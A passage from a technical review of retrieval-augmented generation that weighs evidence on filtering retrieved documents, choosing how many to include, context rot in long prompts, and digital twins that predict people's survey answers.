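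When Pandey instead put a passage with the answer's words at the top, the model lost 41.6 percent of the known answers and gained 14.6 percent of the unknown ones, a net gain of 4.2 points. Smaller models lost more. The smallest lost 100 percent, the highest figure in the study, but that figure is based on 11 questions.

Pandey's conclusion that small models can't use good passages is doubtful, because the passages were probably not that good. The collection was a 2 percent sample of Wikipedia's articles, so it would rarely have included the article a question was about. Yet for 756 of the 1,000 questions, some passage in it contained the answer's words. Many of these must be accidental mentions, such as the year 1889 in an article about something else. In one case counted as a failure, the model replied that it couldn't tell from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*,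 and it may have been right.

The sorting also exaggerates both columns because it is based on one run, so some "known" answers were lucky and would have changed anyway. The net figures don't have this problem because they compare two overall scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama, tested on 200 questions without sorting, scored 24.0 percent without documents and 16.5 to 17.5 percent with them.

Telling a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to use the context only if it helped barely raised its score, from 12.0 percent when told to answer from the context to 12.5 percent. The model scored 19.5 percent without documents. A team that uses a model of this size should therefore treat leaving out all documents as an option, not only as a baseline for comparison.

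### Collections where top-k hardly selects

In a small collection, a top-k cut can look successful while doing almost no selecting. The chance that k documents drawn at random include at least one relevant one is

P = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where N is the size of the collection, R is the number of relevant documents, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table has three relevant documents in every row and adds the chance that a random draw includes all three.

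| Documents in the collection | Documents kept | At least one relevant, by chance | All three relevant, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.5% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 5 | 14.4% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 60.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 15 | 99.1% | 39.9% |

A search that always finds a relevant document among its top 5 is impressive with 1,000 documents, but with 20 documents and a top 10, a random draw does nearly as well. Repantis, Singh and colleagues measure the improvement over chance in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the observed success rate to the chance rate. A search that never fails scores 6.1 bits in the first row of the table and 0.16 bits in the fourth.

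They also give a quick warning sign. When k × R / N reaches 3 to 5, a random draw succeeds 95 to 99 percent of the time, so even a perfect search can't score noticeably higher. This rule assumes a large collection and underestimates the chance rate for a small one. If 10 of 20 documents are kept and 3 of the 20 are relevant, the ratio is 1.5, which implies a chance rate of 78 percent, but the exact rate is 89.5 percent. The full formula is easy to use with numbers this small.

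Lists of software tools are a common example of a small collection, because an assistant often picks from a few dozen. If 4 of 58 tools suit the task, showing the assistant 20 at random would include at least one suitable tool 83 percent of the time.

This is not reassuring, as the last column of the table shows. If the question needs all three documents, even keeping 15 of 20 at random drops at least one of them 60 percent of the time. In a small collection, almost any cut scores well on the easier measure, so only the stricter one is useful. If the whole collection fits in the prompt, a document's low rank is no reason to remove it, because some document has to rank last.

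### When the token limit has already done the filtering

Context is also scarce when the window can hold only a few of the available documents. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, studied an assistant that keeps summaries of old conversations and can restore the original text when a question needs it. Each question had 15 to 18 chunks of conversation, most close to 8,000 tokens, and the window was 32,768 tokens. The program added chunks in order of BM25 score and skipped any that didn't fit.

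A filter set to keep about 90 percent of the useful chunks changed the prompt for 1 of 75 questions. The chunks it rejected were at the bottom of the list, and nearly all of them already did not fit in the context window.

Stricter filters changed the prompts. The table shows the number of right answers out of 75, with a range where the graders could not decide whether an answer was right.

| What the program could restore | Chunks restored, all questions | Input tokens saved | Right answers |
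|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that fits | 292 | 0% | 50 |
| Chunks that pass the lenient filter | 291 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Top 3 | 224 | 15.7% | 49 |
| Chunks that pass a moderate filter | 191 | 25.7% | 52 |
| Top 2 | 150 | 37.3% | 47–48 |
| Chunks that pass a strict filter | 113 | 48.9% | 39–40 |
| Top 1 | 75 | 59.7% | 35–38 |
| Nothing, summaries only | 0 | 82.3% | 23 |

The moderate filter saved a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy. It fixed five answers and broke three, a net gain of two that could easily be chance. The strict filter fixed 4 and broke 14 (p ≈ 0.03, McNemar's test). It had restored nothing for 21 questions. On this evidence, going from four chunks to two or three is fairly safe, but going to one is not.

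Knight and colleagues also give a simple way to check whether a filter will change a prompt, which is to build the prompt without the filter and look at the documents that got in. If they all score above the cut-off, adding the filter won't change the prompt, as long as the program tries whole documents in a fixed order and skips those that don't fit.

### Tests that vary both filtering and the number of documents

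Few tests compare results with and without a filter at several sizes of document set, which is the direct way to learn whether filtering matters more in small sets.

*DeepEra* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific papers, kept the top 3, 5, 10 or 15 passages, with and without its filter. The filter helped at all four settings, and 5 passages worked best. *ReAG* (2025), which answers questions about images, varied the number of retrieved documents while using a filter and found that retrieving too few left out necessary information.

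In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range, giving two Llama models 1 to 64 passages for medical questions. Their improved pipeline, which added a filter and a better search query, beat the ordinary one at every number of passages. But they tested the filter alone only at 32 passages, where it raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

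All three start from large collections, so a filter can replace the documents it removes. Kim and colleagues' filter, for example, worked through the top 256 passages until it had enough. Knight and colleagues did shrink the collection, to two or four chunks per question. Their lenient filter then saved 3.5 to 10 percent of the tokens instead of 0.1 percent, because the context window's limit no longer excluded chunks that the filter would have removed. But they counted only tokens in that experiment and did not collect answers. None of these studies filtered a handful of documents more and less strictly and measured the answers, so the claim that filtering matters more in small sets still rests on reasoning like the keep-or-drop rule.

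### Sending no documents

The rule can reject every document in a small set, in which case the best prompt contains no documents. In Kim and colleagues' improved pipeline, the model answers without any passages whenever the filter rejects them all. Medical experts found nothing relevant among the top 16 passages for 31 percent of the study's 200 development questions.

Poor passages can keep a model from using what it knows. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the small Llama worked them into its answer. More often, poor passages led it to omit essential facts. When the search had missed the evidence for an essential fact, the small Llama included that fact 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent when it had no passages.

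The stronger the model, the better "no documents" looked. The table gives accuracy on five sets of medical exam questions.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary search | Improved search and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Searching hurt the two best models. Filtering the search results recovered part of the loss, and not searching avoided all of it. This seems to conflict with Pandey's results, where documents hurt the small models instead. The two studies used different questions and passages, but in both, the outcome depended on how much the model already knew compared with how much it could get from the search results.

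Kim and colleagues point out that a model's memory is more useful for exam questions than for questions about a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records. If a search of those protocols or records finds nothing, the team should still send no documents, but the prompt should tell the model to report that the search found nothing rather than answer from memory. For general knowledge questions, the prompt can tell the model to use what it knows.

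## Choosing how much to include when context is abundant

Even when a model's context window can hold every document a search returns, a team can choose to include only the best few. A longer prompt is more likely to contain the needed evidence, but the model has to find it among more distractors. As the number of documents grows, accuracy usually rises, levels off and, in many systems, then falls. The best number can be anything from one document to all of them, depending on the search, the model and the question.

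### Position in the prompt

The classic argument for short prompts comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023). As Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, models do worse when the needed information is in the middle of the prompt than when it is at the beginning or end. If so, even harmless documents can lower accuracy by pushing the useful one towards the middle.

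Later tests found other patterns. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) placed a sentence at 11 different depths in long texts and found no notable difference in how well models used it. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell steeply as the passage containing the answer moved from the beginning of the prompt toward the end. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94 percent of questions about neurodegenerative diseases correctly when this short passage came first, and 33 percent when it came near the end. The surrounding text may explain the disagreement. *Context Rot* used essays and scientific papers that mostly had nothing to do with the question, while *Lost in the Haystack* used about 20,000 tokens of text that was related to the question but didn't answer it.

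Sorting documents by relevance also changes where the evidence appears in the prompt, and whether this helps seems to depend on whether the documents are parts of the same text. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, cut long documents into passages of up to 100 tokens and retrieved the best ones for each question. Putting the passages back in their original order worked better than sorting them by similarity on all three question sets. On documents that averaged 184,000 tokens, with 30,000 tokens retrieved, GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent with the original order and 87.8 percent with the sorted order.

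Banerjee and colleagues inserted one or two unrelated facts into randomly assembled book text and retrieved enough lines to include the facts. They gave four models the same lines, ordered either by embedding similarity or by a reranker's scores. Accuracy was higher with the reranker's order in 15 of 20 comparisons, lower in 2 and equal in 3, and average accuracy rose from 71 to 86 percent. Each comparison had only 8 questions, so one answer changed accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

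If all the passages come from one long report, the team should probably keep them in the report's order. Passages from unrelated documents can be ordered from most to least relevant.

### How often more documents hurt

Cao and colleagues make the best case for including more documents. They tested 11 models, from a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 samples: 1,500 questions with short answers, 200 customer-support questions that need long answers, and 191 scientific claims to accept or reject. They ran each model without documents and with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100, ordered as the search ranked them, in reverse, and after reranking.

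Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k documents in order o, which for most of the questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let f(q, 0) be the score without documents. The three measures are

no-degradation rate = share of all cases (q, k, o) in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

retrieval size robustness = share of cases with k above 5 in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller size j

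retrieval order robustness = average over q and k of 1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of f(q, k, o) across the three orders.

Suppose a model gets a question wrong with no documents, right with 5 and 10, wrong with 25, right with 50, wrong with 75 and right with 100. It scores 6 out of 6 on the no-degradation rate, because an answer that starts out wrong can't get worse. It scores 3 out of 5 on size robustness, because the answers at 25 and 75 are worse than answers with fewer documents. If the model is right in two of the three document orders at some size, σ is 0.47 and order robustness at that size is 0.06. If all three orders give the same result, order robustness is 1.

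Cao and colleagues report that every model scored above 75 percent on all three measures, though their introduction makes the weaker claim that the geometric mean of the three was above 75 percent. They conclude that models perform well on ordinary search results, better than earlier tests with artificial distractors suggested.

The scores overstate robustness because questions that a model always gets wrong count as perfectly robust. In Pandey's test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model knew 18.5 percent of the answers and lost 51.2 percent of those when it read search results. Its no-degradation rate would still be 1 − 0.185 × 0.512, or about 91 percent. High size robustness also shows only that adding documents rarely hurts, not that it helps. To keep consistently wrong models from scoring well, Cao and colleagues also multiply the geometric mean of the three measures by average accuracy.

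#### Long answers

Robustness was much lower on the customer-support questions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the natural variation in long answers, which long prompts increase further. The scoring probably contributes too. They graded these answers by ROUGE-2 recall, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so even a tiny drop counts as a full failure. If the number of documents had no effect and a question's six scores differed only by chance, the second score would have a one-in-two chance of matching or beating the first, the third would have a one-in-three chance of matching or beating both earlier scores, and so on. Size robustness would then be about 29 percent.

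#### What perfect robustness would be worth

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy a model would gain if adding documents never made its answers worse. For each context size, they kept the model's best answer at that size or any smaller one, with the documents in any order. GPT-5 gained 8 points and the smallest Qwen3 gained 15, which brought it close to GPT-5.

These gains are upper limits. By 100 documents, the method picks the best of 18 answers, so lucky guesses raise its score. A model that was right half the time by chance would score nearly 100 percent. Using the same number of documents for every question could not achieve these gains, because the best number differs from question to question.

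#### Four other ways to present the documents

The results above come from prompts that simply joined the documents and the question. Cao and colleagues tried four variations:

- **Own knowledge first.** The model drafts an answer without documents, and the draft goes into the prompt with them. This made results somewhat steadier, but it lowered the best score at any size for every family except Claude, because the models relied less on the documents.
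- **No reasoning.** Turning reasoning off, or down to its minimum, hurt the Qwen and GPT models most, even on questions that needed only one document.
- **Forced search tool.** The model has to call a search tool, and the documents arrive as the tool's reply. Claude models did consistently better this way, and for most models this arrangement had the best combination of robustness and accuracy.
- **Optional search tool.** The model decides whether to search. Claude and Gemini models searched more than 99 percent of the time, the smallest Qwen3 87 percent and GPT-5 only 33 percent. The Qwen and GPT models became less robust and less accurate.

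The same 50 documents can therefore help or hurt depending on how they are presented, so a team should choose the format before it tests how many to include.

### Context rot

Hong and colleagues make the best case for sending less context. They work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and benefits if developers distrust long prompts, but they published their code. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight prompt lengths.

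In the basic test, models answered a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", the sentence said that the classmate's advice was to write every week. The question and the sentence stayed the same as more irrelevant text was added. The models did well with short texts and worse with longer ones. Accuracy fell faster when the sentence's wording was less similar to the question's. These cases are a fair model of real searches, since users rarely phrase a question like its answer.

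The study also tested near-misses, which are passages that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. When the question was about advice from a classmate, a near-miss might give advice from a college professor, or advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believed. Adding one near-miss lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Some near-misses did more harm than others, and these differences grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. This part of the study used only one hidden sentence for each of two topics, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

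The most realistic test used 306 questions about old chat conversations. All the model families did markedly worse when given the full history, about 113,000 tokens, than when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In one example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

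Hong and colleagues made the focused prompts from labelled evidence that they corrected by hand, so these prompts contain what a perfect filter would keep. The comparison therefore shows how much a long prompt worsens the output, but not how much of that loss a real filter could prevent.

Hong and colleagues also found that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled. This need not contradict Laitenberger and colleagues, because the two studies shuffled different things. In *Context Rot*, the surrounding text was filler, and a coherent essay may draw more of the model's attention than shuffled sentences. In Laitenberger and colleagues' study, the retrieved passages were themselves the evidence, and a story is harder to follow out of order.

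### The size of the useful passage

How well a model performs on a long prompt also depends on how much of the prompt is useful. Bianchi and colleagues gave seven models the same distractors with a small, medium or large useful passage. For a question about a gene, the small passage was one sentence containing the answer. The medium passage added the database query that found the answer, and the large one also added the rows the query returned.

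| Model | Small passage | Large passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 74% | 92% |

With the small passage and no distractors, these models scored between 96 and 98 percent, so the small passage contained enough information and the distractors caused the loss. Position also mattered less with the larger passage. As the passage moved from the start towards the end, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84 to 65 percent with the large passage and from 94 to 33 percent with the small one.

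Bianchi and colleagues conclude that size itself matters. Repetition could partly explain this, because in their example the returned rows give the gene's location several more times. Position made less difference at every size on general-knowledge questions, where the larger versions added neighbouring Wikipedia paragraphs.

If a filter cuts a useful document down to its best sentence but leaves in several distractors, which look relevant but don't contain the answer, the model is more likely to miss the evidence. It is safer to remove whole distractors and keep the paragraphs around a good passage. The opposite mistake is to split a collection into tiny pieces and then include a hundred of them in the prompt.

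### What moves the best number

#### The search

Better search methods need fewer documents. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) gave one to five documents to very small models meant for phones. With the strongest search method, the 135-million-parameter model's exact-match score on one set of questions fell steadily from 0.343 with one document to 0.293 with five. With a weaker method, about three documents worked best, and with BM25, the weakest, accuracy was still rising at five.

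Killingback and colleagues explain this in terms of signal and noise. If the first document nearly always contains the answer, the others add mostly noise, but if it often doesn't, each further document is another chance to find the answer. Suppose a strong search ranks the only needed document first for 70 percent of questions, second for 10 percent and third for 4 percent, while a weak search ranks it first for 30 percent and second to fifth for 15, 10, 8 and 5 percent. Under the keep-or-drop rule for a mild distractor, a document is worth keeping if it has at least a 7 percent chance of adding the evidence, so the strong search should send two documents and the weak one four.

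Training may exaggerate the decline, because the models were trained with one to three documents per question, not four or five. That can't explain why results with BM25 kept improving.

#### The number of facts the answer needs

Questions that need several facts call for far more documents than questions that need one. Banerjee and colleagues tested questions about news articles that require two to four facts. They found that the top 10 passages contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of questions, but every needed fact for only 19 percent. Measuring only whether the search found something useful would therefore make 10 passages look sufficient.

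The number grows quickly in their book texts. The table shows how many of the 5,671 lines in a million-character text a system had to retrieve to be sure of having all the facts needed for every question.

| Search method | One fact needed | Two facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embeddings | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

These are worst cases, because the hardest question determines each number. The reranker made a single fact trivial to find, but when there were two facts, it still needed 149 lines to catch both. In one example, the question is who cannot eat Brandade, a fish dish, and the relevant line says that Stuart is vegan, which doesn't closely resemble the question.

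#### The target

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Cite?*, had models predict which papers a new computer science paper would cite, after reading the titles and abstracts of similar papers. Most models improved as the number of retrieved papers rose from 5 to 15 and then got worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving. Zheng and colleagues recommend 10 as a compromise between accuracy, cost and delay, although most models did better with 15.

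A reference list has dozens of entries, so any retrieved paper may be one of the right answers. The best number of papers to include is therefore probably higher than for a question with a single answer.

#### The model

Gemini may do better because irrelevant papers harm its predictions less. Zheng and colleagues attribute its advantage to its large context window, but that is unlikely, because 15 titles and abstracts of 200 to 400 tokens each come to 6,000 tokens at most. Another of their tests gives some support for the first explanation. They replaced a growing share of the retrieved papers with irrelevant ones and measured what share of a paper's real references appeared among the model's first 20 predictions.

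| Retrieved papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.055 |
| No irrelevant papers added | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| 40% irrelevant | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| 80% irrelevant | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| All irrelevant | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.056 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well with a list of papers that was 80 percent irrelevant as with no list, and did worse when the whole list was irrelevant. Gemini did no worse even when every paper was irrelevant, so a model like it can handle a longer list.

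Similarly, Shim and colleagues found that sending the full text worked better than sending the top five passages for the closed models they tested, but not for the weaker open ones.

### Selected and continuous text at the same length

A filtered prompt is usually shorter, which may explain its advantage. Banerjee and colleagues controlled for length. They took book texts of 200,000 to 1 million characters, ranked the lines by similarity to the question, and kept just enough to include every needed fact, which left between 46,000 and 217,000 characters. They compared this selection with an unfiltered stretch of book text of about the same length that contained the same facts.

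Neither kind of prompt was better overall. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, with differences of 0 to 6 points. GPT-4o did better with the selected lines at four of five lengths, by 9 to 31 points. GPT-4.1 did better with the continuous text at every length, by 9 to 34 points, and the Claude models mostly did better with it too.

A selection that contained all the evidence may have done worse than the continuous text because its lines were chosen for their resemblance to the question, so they probably included more near-misses. The continuous text also kept sentences together with their neighbours, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It is also small, with only one book at each length. At about 90,000 characters, four models did 25 to 34 points worse with the selected lines, which seems to be due more to that book than to the length.

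In practice, a team would not keep hundreds of lines just to be safe, and it couldn't know how many were enough. But the result is a reason not to assume that selected text is better. A filter that doesn't make the prompt much shorter may not help much.

### Whole documents

When the relevant document is known and short, the simplest method is to send all of it. Laitenberger and colleagues tested this on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2 percent with the full text, higher than with any retrieval method, and every retrieval method improved steadily as its token limit increased.

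With longer documents, Laitenberger and colleagues found that when passages stayed in their original order, accuracy rose until the prompt reached about 30,000 tokens, then levelled off and declined. They recommend favouring recall over precision up to the length a model handles well, and removing irrelevant passages when the prompt would be longer than that. The 30,000-token figure is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering questions about one document at a time.

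Whole documents can also work better than excerpts because they keep information that excerpts lose. Banerjee and colleagues gave models 11 scientific papers and asked questions that identified the right paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title, neither of which appears in a paragraph from the middle of the paper. The table shows the average score from a judge model on the 38 questions that had an answer.

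| Model | All 11 papers | Best result with three retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 |

All five models did better with the full papers than with retrieved paragraphs. They declined to answer 24 to 40 percent of these questions when given the paragraphs, compared with 13 to 18 percent when given the full papers. Adding each paper's title and abstract to the paragraphs helped four of the five models, so part of the loss came from missing labels rather than missing text. Retrieving ten paragraphs instead of three might also have narrowed the gap.

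### Models from late 2026

Most of the evidence for context rot comes from models from 2024 and 2025, and on some tests the effect has nearly disappeared. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), a survey, describes OpenAI's MRCR test, in which a model has to find a particular request among several similar ones in a long conversation. The survey notes that GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on such tests, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. When GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million, accuracy declined beyond 256,000 tokens.

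GPT-6 Astra, released in the second half of 2026, has mostly closed this gap. The developer Simon Willison reports that it scored 100 percent on OpenAI's version with eight similar items at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent at 512,000 to 1 million. For this model, length alone is a weak reason to remove documents, at least when the task is to find a particular passage.

Accuracy still falls with longer prompts on tasks that require combining information from across the prompt. The website Agentpedia gives results on GraphWalks, in which the model has to trace connections through a network described in the prompt. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger drop, from 85.9 to 68.1. These drops don't measure context rot alone because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a longer prompt in this test means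 a larger network, which makes the problem harder.

Neither test uses near-miss documents like those a search returns. MUDDLE does, and in August 2026 it found losses of up to about 6 points with three current models, though not the largest ones. These results suggest that the harm from length has shrunk a lot for at least one leading model, but it is less clear that the harm from misleading content has shrunk.

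Cost remains a reason to send less. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, a 500,000-token prompt costs $10 and a 10,000-token prompt costs 10 cents. If both give equally good answers, the short prompt is the better choice for anyone who asks more than a few questions.

### Finding the best number for one's own system

A team that has a few hundred questions with known answers can measure in a day or two how the amount of context affects its model's accuracy. It helps to know which documents each answer needs.

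1. Split the questions in two, one half for choosing the number and the other for checking it.
2. Fix everything else first, including the model, the reranker, the length of the passages, their order and whether they arrive as a tool's reply.
3. Run the search once for each question and save a long ranked list, so that every smaller set is the top of the same list.
4. Answer every question with no documents, then with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and with everything if it fits. Doubling the number or so at each step is enough, because one document more or less rarely matters in a list of 50.
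5. At each size, record accuracy and whether every needed document was present.
6. Choose the smallest number whose accuracy is not clearly below the best.
7. Compare that number with the current setting on the second half of the questions.

The table shows invented results for 300 questions in the first half.

| Documents | All needed documents present | Right when all present | Right when some missing | Right overall |
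|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 18% | 60% |
| 20 | 80% | 84% | 14% | 70% |
| 50 | 88% | 79% | 12% | 71% |
| 100 | 92% | 74% | 10% | 69% |

The overall figure combines the other three. At 20 documents, for example, it is 0.80 × 84 + 0.20 × 14, or 70 percent. Adding documents raises accuracy until the growing difficulty of reading them outweighs the benefit of finding more evidence, which happens here at around 50 documents.

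Twenty documents is a better choice than 50, although 50 has the highest score. The gap is one point, or about three of the 300 questions. If 30 answers changed between the two sizes, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Sending 20 documents also costs less than half as much.

Part of the fall from 90 to 74 percent in accuracy with complete evidence comes from a change in the questions, not from distractors. Questions whose evidence appears only at rank 60 join the group at 100 documents, and they are probably harder than those whose evidence comes first. To measure the harm from distractors, a team should follow the same questions throughout, such as the 60 percent that already had complete evidence at 5 documents, and check accuracy on them at 20, 50 and 100.

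If those answers don't get worse as the list grows, the model tolerates distractors, and the team can safely send more documents. If they do get worse, a better reranker would help more than a longer list, because it would bring the evidence into a shorter list.

The best number of documents may also depend on the kind of question. If performance peaks at 3 documents for questions about a single fact and at 50 for questions that compare several reports, then 20 documents, the overall peak, suits neither group. A separate setting for each kind would work better, provided the system can tell them apart before it answers.

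The result applies only to the system that produced it. A new model, a better search or longer passages can each move the peak, so it makes sense to save the questions and the script and rerun the test after any of these changes.

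## When the target is a person's answers, an author's text or a future event

The tests described so far mostly use questions with answers that someone can look up, but some targets have no such answer. For example, a company may want to predict how a particular customer would fill in a survey, write a letter the way its director would, or estimate the chance that a strike ends by Friday. It would then choose documents from the customer's earlier answers, the director's old letters or recent news.

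A perfect match with these targets is unrealistic, because people contradict themselves, an author would not write the same letter twice, and even a good forecaster doesn't know the future. A model can also score well without using the documents, by answering as the average person would. A score therefore means little without a floor, the score of a simple rule or a model without the documents, and a ceiling, the best score realistically possible.

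| Target | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answers | The average person's answer, or the model's guess with no facts about the person | How well the person repeats the same answers later |
| An author's text | The model's text without any of the author's writing | No direct measure, because the author writes each text once |
| A future event | How often such events happen (the base rate) | No fixed limit, but a prediction market's price is a demanding benchmark |

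### Staying near the average

To measure accuracy on survey answers, researchers usually divide the distance between the prediction and the person's answer by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

A model can score well on this measure by making safe guesses. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone has an average accuracy of 0.87. A model that predicts 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 puts the people in the right order but is always two points too high, so its accuracy is only 0.67. Correlation measures whether people with higher answers also get higher predictions. On correlation, the second model scores 1, and the first scores 0 by convention because its predictions never vary.

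A team needs the first kind of closeness to learn what customers think on average and the second to tell customers apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual, because many of the models simply stayed close to how people usually score.

### Twin-2K-500

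A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person, based on information about that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a widely used dataset for testing such twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and purchases. Two weeks later, they repeated 88 of the questions. The model read each person's answers to the other questions and predicted their answers to those 88.

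The best-known result is an accuracy of 71.72 percent with GPT-4.1 mini. People matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72 percent, and the twins' score is 87.67 percent of that by the paper's calculation. But random guessing scored 59.17 percent, which is already 72 percent of people's own consistency. Measured from that floor, the twins covered 56 percent of the distance to the ceiling:

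(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

Even this is generous, because a model that has read nothing about a person can still predict fairly well how people answer surveys. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured that higher baseline in 19 new studies, which compared the answers of people from the same dataset with those of their digital twins.

| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
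|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model beat random guessing by 0.119 with the full set of answers and by 0.105 with no personal information. Deleting the 486 answers that aren't demographic would lower accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The same deletion would lower the twins' correlation by about a quarter, although that correlation is already weak at 0.197.

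Knowledge from training can also make a model worse at predicting people's answers. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct number, 54. People mostly guess, and their guesses move towards whatever number the question mentions first, so 54 usually doesn't match the person's answer.

### Does a longer history help?

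Twins given 500 of a person's answers scored 0.757, and twins given only demographics scored 0.765. This is best read as showing that the extra answers didn't improve accuracy, which agrees with Peng and colleagues, and not that they lowered it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) reports these scores from an analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins that Florès posted on the archive Zenodo earlier that year. The paper limits the claim to accuracy because the subsample was too small to detect a gain in correlation. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic survey samples, and so has a commercial stake in the subject.

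Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation from their own experiment. They gave two models about 30 facts on each of 14,000 Europeans, including their country, age and personal values, and asked 15 questions about attitudes. They also estimated the typical answer of people with the same profile. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with that typical answer, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's. People's own answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical one. The models' answers were therefore closer to the typical answer than real people's are, and a few more facts about the person may only make the models' answers more stereotypical.

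Two other studies point the opposite way. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the agents matched people's answers 83% as well as people matched their own, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics. This is a much larger gain than in the Twin-2K-500 data. Peng and colleagues note that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

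Kinzinger and Hartmann ran the second study themselves, using data from 500 people in a long-running German household survey. Their models predicted 183 answers from 38 demographic facts plus 0, 182, 364, 546 or 728 other answers. With the raw answers in the prompt and no reasoning step, Qwen 3's accuracy rose from 0.706 with demographics alone to 0.762 with all 728 other answers added, and its correlation rose from 0.265 to 0.504. Its accuracy with no personal information was about 0.65.

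Averaged over all the models and prompt formats, adding the first 182 answers did not change accuracy. For Gemma 4 with reasoning, adding them lowered accuracy from 0.748 to 0.705, and the model needed 364 answers to do slightly better than with demographics alone. A team that tests only a short history may wrongly conclude that history doesn't help.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is how closely the history resembles the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann held out a random fifth of one survey's questions, so a person's other answers about the same job, home or family usually stayed in the prompt. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, about which a personality test gives little information. A company should test on questions as different from its records as the ones it wants to ask. As a precaution, *Necessary for What?* (2026) skips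 questions from the same family as the target question when it picks eight earlier answers from a Pew survey to put in the prompt.

### Choosing among a person's answers

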